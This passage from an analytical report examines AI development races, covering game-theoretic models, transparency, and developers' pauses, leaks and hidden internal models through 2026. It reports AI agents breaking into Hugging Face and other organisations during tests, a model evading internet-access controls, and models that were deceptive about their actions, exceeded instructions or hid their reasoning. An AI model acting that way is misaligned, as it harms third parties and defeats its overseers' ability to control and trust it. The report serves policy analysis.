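The two main predictions failed. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. Players did choose Unsafe significantly more often in the 10% version, which Fernández Domingos and Han added after seeing the first results.

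The scoring rules may explain some of this, because they gave players a good reason to take a little risk in every version. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win, and even in the most dangerous version it carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Playing Unsafe once earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize.

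The effect in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant without players' first-round choices. The effect also reversed if a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, with players who were further ahead having slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

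The evidence that players respond to each other is stronger. When a player chose Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 80% higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. That fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm races if it expects its rival to. But each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game, so the analysis can't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

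The experiment also didn't test how people behave when they can endanger an opponent or hide their progress, both of which matter for AI. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and players saw each other's moves, scores and accumulated risk after every round.

### Why transparency can help or harm

These models seem to conflict on transparency, partly because the word means different things in each. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams make only one choice, and they learn how capable their rivals are before making it. A team can use this information to decide how careful to be, but not to reward or punish a rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm learns whether its rival has sped up, and can race in response. That threat makes restraint worthwhile, so faster detection makes restraint easier.

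Publishing test scores and checking whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace may therefore have opposite effects. The leading AI developers have recently tended to be close together in capability. Without an agreement, scores that confirm this could encourage them to cut corners, much as firms in Kocourek's model work harder when they learn they are level. If the developers had agreed to slow down, an evaluator could watch for secret acceleration without publishing scores. It would only need to tell the others whether each developer was keeping to the agreement.

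If a sudden capability gain puts the leader far ahead and every developer knows the size of the gap, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take more care without losing its lead. It can still do so if it hides the gain, as long as it knows how far behind its rivals are. But if it can't rule out that rivals are hiding progress too, it may keep skimping on safety to stay ahead of competitors that are in fact far behind.

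Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove the contest in Gan's model and also make companies take into account all the danger they create. They would work from one shared frontier, so each company's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each company would therefore weigh the full danger against the full benefit, as it would under a common rule, and slow to the same pace.

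Real disclosure would fall well short of this. If a company published its findings a month late, it would keep a month's head start. Companies could also keep their most valuable research private, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement could use whatever they published. Partial openness could even speed up the field. It would spread breakthroughs for everyone to improve, as in Boudreau and Lakhani's open contest, while leaving companies enough private research to keep racing.

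### Where the models are weakest

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms agree about how dangerous their technology is, but real AI developers may not. In the worked example, a firm that believes the hazard rate is 0.4 prefers racing to pacing. Even if its rival thinks the rate is 0.8, the rival can't maintain restraint alone, and better monitoring won't help because the first firm doesn't want to slow down. Evidence about the danger would help, but this is a different kind of transparency from evidence about progress.

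A more serious problem in a winner-take-all race is that the threat of future racing works only if rivals have time to carry it out. The race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* never ends, so a firm caught cheating faces a racing rival for as long as both survive. But if a developer could secretly reach a decisive capability, its rivals would have no chance to respond. A firm that expected to reach that point within the deployment lag would have less reason to cooperate than the model suggests, and more reason to hide its progress.

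The case for slowing down also assumes that safety improves during the delay. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same speed whether firms race or pause. In Gan's model, if safety research adds nothing during the delay, slowing down has no benefit and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies. Some safety work may need access to the most advanced systems, in which case a pause would achieve less than these models imply. But a pause could achieve more if a company devoted more effort to safety during it.

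Companies in the models may also be more selfish than real ones. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms considered the harm to society. The people who run real companies presumably also want to stay alive. But someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster has a further reason to race, which corresponds to high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

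Competition can make firms wait as well as hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that it can lead firms to deploy AI too early when there is an advantage in being first. But firms may also delay entering the market to learn from a rival's experiments. A developer unsure whether a new kind of system is safe might let someone else release one first. It could meanwhile develop its own at full speed, so a late release wouldn't show that its development had slowed.

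In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can't choose how long their progress stays hidden. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, every firm has the same deployment lag and can't shorten it by announcing a system or lengthen it by keeping the system internal. The model therefore supports the claim that hidden progress makes racing more likely, but it doesn't establish that racing makes developers hide their progress.

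## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

By the autumn of 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each built a powerful language model and chosen to delay its public release. By the end of March 2023, all three had opened a chatbot to the public, largely because of the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had put together in about two weeks.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Google described its LaMDA model publicly in 2021, so rivals knew about it. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's leaders had told staff that false answers from a chatbot would damage the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, since a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce its search advertising income.

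Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay the company published in March 2023, says it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it was wary of speeding up the field by showing off new abilities. It began to release Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. By this account, Anthropic kept quiet to avoid prompting others to race, which is nearly the opposite of racing in secret. Another possible explanation is that the company, then about a year old, lacked the staff and chips to serve the public.

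OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release it early the next year. According to a New York Times report by Kevin Roose, some executives began to worry in November that a rival would release a chatbot first. They also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. Staff took 13 days to turn an older, weaker model into ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for another three and a half months.

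OpenAI attributed the long wait before GPT-4's release to safety work. According to the model's system card, forecasters told OpenAI that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce how much the launch accelerated the race. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 anyway. It said it had recently learned that a quiet launch achieves little when anyone can easily try the new abilities. It also kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety.

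Google responded to ChatGPT quickly. The New York Times reported that its managers declared a "code red" in December. By January, according to the paper, they planned to show more than 20 AI products that year and to "recalibrate" how much risk they would accept. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled colleagues who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that a group of senior managers had made the decision and that Bard was only a limited experiment.

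Google's change of course is some of the clearest evidence that competition speeds up releases, because the company had much the same technology before and after ChatGPT's launch. Google mainly learned from the launch how many people wanted a chatbot, and learned little about how to build one. In most patent-race models, firms already know what the prize is worth, but ChatGPT's launch made the prize look larger to everyone.

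### How OpenAI responded to DeepSeek and Gemini 3

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1. It published the model's weights and a paper on its methods. OpenAI already had a better model, o3, which it had announced in December but not released. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and promised to "pull up some releases".

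There is little sign that he did so with the main models. The smaller o3-mini came out on 31 January, about when OpenAI had said in December that it would. The full o3 was due shortly afterwards but didn't appear until April.

DeepSeek had a clearer effect on secrecy. A company gains less by hiding its method once a rival has given away a comparable one. OpenAI had previously hidden most of its models' written reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but it began to show users more of it less than three weeks after R1's release. Altman also admitted after R1 that OpenAI might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August, the company published two open-weight language models, its first since 2019.

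Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, prompted a more obvious rush at OpenAI. Google's model beat OpenAI's on many public benchmarks. According to press reports of an internal memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, a month after GPT-5.1. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model.

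OpenAI said the new model had been in development for many months. It can't have been developed in the ten days after the code red, but the code red may have brought forward its launch. A company that already has a finished or nearly finished model can respond to a rival faster than it could develop a new one. Bursts of releases can therefore make research look more responsive to competition than it is.

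Testing may also have become shorter. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities sometimes had only days, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true, since a company that automates its tests still chooses whether to use the time saved for more tests.

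### Safety rules with exceptions for rivals

Later that month, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. OpenAI may now relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

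OpenAI argues that strict safeguards protect nobody if a careless rival is already offering the same dangerous ability. This argument is strongest when the two systems are close substitutes. If OpenAI's model is much better, or reaches many more people, releasing it with weaker safeguards could still add a lot of danger. The company making this judgement would also gain from a faster release.

Anthropic already had a similar exception. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. In Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant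 lead over a competitor.

Under this rule, only a company with a large lead has to slow down. That fits the older patent-race models but is the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader waits only for a follower that is close behind. If a typical lead of seven weeks doesn't count as significant, the rule would rarely require a pause.

Both clauses also depend on what companies know about each other. OpenAI's applies only if a rival releases its system, so a system the rival uses only internally wouldn't count. To apply its clause, Anthropic has to estimate its lead, which is hard if rivals may be hiding progress.

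### The leak and restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect. Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly accessible data store. The company confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change". It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the leak brought the news forward by only 12 days.

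Anthropic then published the model's scores but did not put the model on general sale. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to prepare. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to companies and other organisations that maintain important software, including Google and Microsoft, even though both compete with Anthropic in AI.

The leaked draft described the model as very expensive to run, which suggests another reason to limit access. Anthropic charged Glasswing members five times its price for Claude Opus 4.6. If cost had been the only problem, though, it could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay that much. The restriction also brought publicity, because calling a product too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is. Neither explanation rules out safety as a reason, but both mean that Anthropic gave up less by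 withholding the model than it might seem.

Mythos Preview is the closest case so far to the sudden capability gain this report covers. Anthropic kept the model quiet for a few weeks and then announced it, but kept secret how it had built the model and continued to use it internally. If Anthropic had feared its rivals' reaction above all else, it would have had little reason to publish a detailed account of the model's abilities. But a leak had already made the announcement much less surprising, so it is hard to know how long Anthropic would have waited otherwise.

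### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing AI research, but it doesn't commit anyone to using them.

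The same month, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that should have kept the agents isolated. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety. The pause covered two weeks of the training that prepares new models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

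In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was progressing faster because it increasingly helped build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety research.

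Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

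OpenAI had been moving in the same direction. A few days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described the company's appeal for outside help. Altman had also raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). He now endorsed Amodei's call and promised to accept outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but didn't commit to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive.

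Governments were less keen on a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Critics questioned whether Amodei was the right person to make the case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning the current race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in an agreement that slows everyone down and preserves its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The objection is harder to apply to Altman, whose company would have been agreeing to stay behind.

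A columnist in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compared the essay with a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the size of the prize, the gap between two competitors and the danger they see, the model has four outcomes:

- Both pause.
- Both race.
- Both would like to pause but each fears that the other won't.
- The leader pauses while the follower sprints.

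The columnist argues that Amodei expects the last of these from China and would prevent it by restricting China's supply of chips. In the model, that outcome ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse. A larger prize for winning also leaves less room for agreement, so leaders who say the winner takes everything make a pause harder to arrange.

Another practical difficulty, according to the column, is that a limit on the speed of AI research would need inspectors inside the companies, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Similarly, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

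### What the companies did next

On 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay appeared, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and most other use of its most capable models.

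OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted between 6 and 11 days, depending on when it began. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused.

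Rivals have little reason to match a pause that ends without notice. OpenAI had not agreed to report the restart, and it may have wanted to finish its account of the security work first. Still, the delay shows that a company can be slow to disclose the end of a pause even when it was open about pausing.

The pause also did not affect most of OpenAI's business. According to its list of releases, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as almost as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price.

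#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had escaped its restrictions. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes exceeded its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model was also more inclined to do things nobody had authorised.

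The decision put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so it lost only part of its investment.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after its predecessor would have appeared. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the main prices by 20%, and that in its own tests the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one benchmark at a twentieth of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had delayed one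 model for safety and soon released a more capable one, with more monitoring and stricter filters.

#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic made the largest voluntary delay of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve future models.

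Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying the aim of the delay was "to improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and alignment is how well it behaves as its makers intend. No specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would recover some of the lost time.

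Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but did not offer a matching delay. They proposed limits on how far AI systems could surpass people, which society could raise as safety improved. They also wanted common standards so that careful companies wouldn't lose out to faster ones, and said their own September pause had been costly, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

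All of these pauses were short compared with the pace of the field. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model has stayed at the top of that index, so Anthropic could lose a typical lead through the delay. The delay is still far shorter than the four extra years that a common rule would add in Gan's model. The 14-day wait matters even less, because if Anthropic trained a new frontier model every three months, its researchers could still use the latest one about 85% of the time.

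Anthropic also sped up for much of the year. METR's autumn review found that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed since the previous October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to draw rivals into a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices attract staff and customers. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this strategy contradictory. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that it encourages rivals to race on speed as well as on careful practices, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place instead.

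### Safety and other motives

Companies gave safety as the reason for every delay in 2026, but each delay also has a less admirable explanation.

| Decision | What continued | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April | Internal use and sales to selected organisations | The model was costly to run, and the warnings were good publicity |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra | The Hugging Face attack had damaged its reputation |
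| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Sales and launches of smaller models | It needed computing power for customers |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Further training of the same base model | GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as good and much cheaper |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | Smaller research projects | METR had just reported how fast it was accelerating |

Computing power was scarce. Siddiqui reports that, at about the time Altman suggested a joint pause, demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Stopping a training run frees chips for paying customers, and a joint pause would have let OpenAI do this without falling behind its rivals.

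Scarce computing power doesn't explain the September pause very well, though it is a better explanation for restricting access to an expensive model. OpenAI began the pause after a specific security failure, paused safety tests as well as training, and resumed within days of fixing the flaws. A company that mainly wanted more chips for its customers would have gained little from such a brief stop.

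Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, especially when a statement requires no sacrifice. Alberto mentions a common view that Amodei's first essay was marketing before Anthropic's share sale. Warnings can suggest to investors that the product is powerful, and can win over regulators. They can also frighten investors, particularly when a chief executive says his company should improve its products more slowly.

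The timing of the second essay is more informative. According to UA.News, Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the company had raised $81.3 billion. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, so the announcement can't have raised the price at which Anthropic sold the shares. An earlier announcement might have lowered that price, so the share sale could explain the announcement's timing, but it doesn't explain the delay itself.

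A delay that costs money is better evidence of a company's motives than an essay. In the earlier example of a model that brings in an extra $20 billion a year, losing first place for six weeks would cost about $2.3 billion. Anthropic may have expected to lose much less, because its smaller projects continued and a later start lets a company use newer methods. It also wanted Congress to impose similar rules on its rivals, and a voluntary delay made that request more credible. Such political benefits give even a sincere company a reason to prefer some forms of restraint over others.

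The evidence that a company acted out of concern for safety is strongest when it found a specific fault and stopped the activity that caused it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this description well. OpenAI could have released the model, which did better than its predecessor on some tasks, and OpenAI's staff named the tests on which it did worse. Having the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol made Astra easier to shelve, but this better explains why OpenAI was able to wait than why it wanted to.

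### The cases that nobody sees

Companies usually announce their delays, while much of the evidence for hurrying comes from leaked memos and unhappy employees, so counting cases can't show which is more common. There is also no large AI developer without rivals to use as a comparison. The best substitute is a company whose behaviour changed soon after a competitor acted, as Google's did after ChatGPT was released, but customer demand changed at the same time.

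The record of concealment is even less complete, because outsiders can't study secrets that developers have successfully kept. The known examples were brief. Mythos Preview stayed hidden for about a month after Anthropic's staff began using it, and OpenAI's return to training stayed hidden for three weeks. These cases don't show that AI secrets usually come out quickly, because any longer-kept secrets may not have come out yet.

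Suppose companies hid one new capability at the start of each month in 2026, keeping half of them secret for one month and the other half for two years. By the end of the year, outsiders would know about all six capabilities that were hidden for a month and none of the others. They would conclude that companies typically hide a gain for a month, when the true average was more than a year.

The cases can disprove claims about what developers always do. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's abilities when it believed it had made a large advance, so developers don't always hide their gains. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day a rival launched a new model, so competition doesn't always force a release. But neither company believed it had a decisive advantage, and a developer that did would have much more to gain from keeping quiet.

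## Whether a large capability gain could be kept secret

In 2026, evaluators examined several AI companies from the inside, and some companies began to describe models they weren't selling. These accounts give a rough idea of how much the public doesn't see and who would find out if a developer tried to hide a larger capability gain.

### How far internal systems are ahead of public ones

Developers always have their newest systems before anyone else, because they need time to test and finish them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 9 and 12 months earlier. Anthropic released versions of that model in June and October 2024, so the time between training and release was between two and nine months, depending on which version he meant.

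These models were not necessarily far ahead of the competition before their release. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was testing prototypes and components but had no complete internal system much more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. The companies also shared private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR's published summary does not quantify the gap between internal and public models, and METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

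METR's assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. For most of the assessment, at least one company was therefore using a model much more capable than any it sold. METR published its findings on 19 May, six weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

By the summer, Anthropic also had a model it didn't plan to sell. Its risk report of 14 August described "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller step than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release.

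METR's November report on Anthropic listed two more. The table combines its training dates, as The Indian Express gives them, with the earlier cases.

| System | When the company had it | When the public got confirmation | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | Launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | A leak, which Anthropic confirmed |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report |
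| Anthropic's Model 3 | August or September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | METR's report |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September or October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | METR's report |

This is better evidence than a list of leaks, because METR could see models that nobody had exposed. The models it listed were all less than about four months old, apart from one unreleased model from 2022. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and turned down a few of its requests.

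The recent lags are shorter than GPT-4's, but each month of lag now hides more progress. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's own capability index. At 1.9 times that rate, which is METR's estimate of the recent pace, they would gain about 26 points a year, and a three-month lag would hide about 6.5 points of progress instead of 3.4. If five points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a model three months ahead could now handle tasks about two and a half times as long as the public model could, up from about 1.6 times as long at the earlier rate.

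#### Proofs from unreleased models

Outsiders can also use mathematical results to judge the gap, because they can check a proof without seeing the model that found it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found new results about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The model worked by itself for about a day and a half, split the work among 60 sub-agents and tried 650 ideas, according to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*.

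On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model and warned that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

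In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published what he believes is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* described it as unconfirmed. But Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had run Alpöge's proof-checking code on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks.

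OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later described the gain in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a particular new model, solutions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. This is close to a sudden capability gain in the strict sense, at least in mathematics, and OpenAI chose to announce it. Pachocki didn't say how long the company had known about the gain before announcing it.

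The proofs show that both companies had internal models that could do things no public model had done. They are much weaker evidence of how far ahead those models were in other fields, such as AI research.

#### What employees say

In late autumn 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Today, they described unreleased models reportedly "far more capable" than the public ones. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* reports that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

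This is a single account that many outlets repeated. The summaries give no scores, and worried employees are more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones. METR's figures suggest a smaller gap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times the old rate, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff using the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered those guesses very weak evidence.

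The gap in late 2026 was probably months of progress, not years. But the companies themselves may not know its exact size, and may leave a gain unannounced because they haven't noticed it. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Some models also hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations, according to the Axios account relayed in NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*.

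### What would give a jump away

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. Suppose each person who knows about a jump has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The secret then has an 86% chance of lasting three months if 50 people know, but only a 5% chance if 1,000 do. In the earlier example of a $100 billion prize, where secrecy raised the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, hiding the jump would be worth $8.6 billion with 50 people and $0.5 billion with 1,000. In reality, most people would never leak and a few would leak almost anything, so a company can improve its odds by choosing carefully whom to tell.

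Hiding a new model conflicts with using it to race. The model speeds up research only if researchers use it, and the more of them use it, the more people know what it can do. When Anthropic opened Mythos Preview for internal review in February 2026, one of its researchers, Nicholas Carlini, tested it on his laptop between events at a wedding in Bali, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. A company could confine such a model to a guarded room, but the company would then get much less work out of it.

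Leaks to the press are the most visible kind. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June The Information obtained a memo in which Altman told employees about plans to restrict OpenAI's next release. Leaks through staff who change jobs are less visible but worse for a developer in a race, because those staff take what they know straight to a rival. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids employees to take files or pass on confidential methods, but it is hard to stop them from remembering which approaches worked. A new employer might learn a lot just from which projects a recruit is keen to start.

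#### Computing power and money

Satellite images can show the size of a data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but they can't show what its chips are used for. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work rather than the final training of models it released. Spending on a secret model could easily go unnoticed in a budget of that size.

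Using a finished model can cost far less. Anthropic's model produced 31 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) while working on the zeta function. At the price Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview's output, those would cost less than $4,000. Nobody outside the company would notice spending that small, even if the result were extraordinary.

Suppliers see more of a developer's activity than the public does. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which is also one of its main rivals. Google might therefore notice if Anthropic suddenly wanted much more computing power, but it would have to guess why, because higher demand from customers would produce the same orders.

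#### Accidents and ambition

A very capable system's actions can also reveal that it exists. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI hadn't yet released the most capable model involved, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Similarly, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the Anthropic models that broke into real systems during tests was an internal research model.

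Incidents like these can remain hidden for some time. Anthropic found its cases in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and the earliest dated from April. An incident also reveals a particular ability, such as breaking into computers, and may be little evidence of whether the model is unusually good at research.

Scientists' wish for recognition can bring a gain to light faster. Alpöge messaged Amodei on a Sunday night to ask about publishing his proof, and posted it that Friday, in the week Anthropic's shares began trading. He admitted the timing was "horrible", but wrote that he "just could not live" if he waited longer. In terms of Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, the researcher received the rewards for publication, while the company would bear much of the harm from revealing its AI's abilities. A developer that wanted to hide a capability gain would have to keep such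 people silent or pay them enough to make up for the lost credit.

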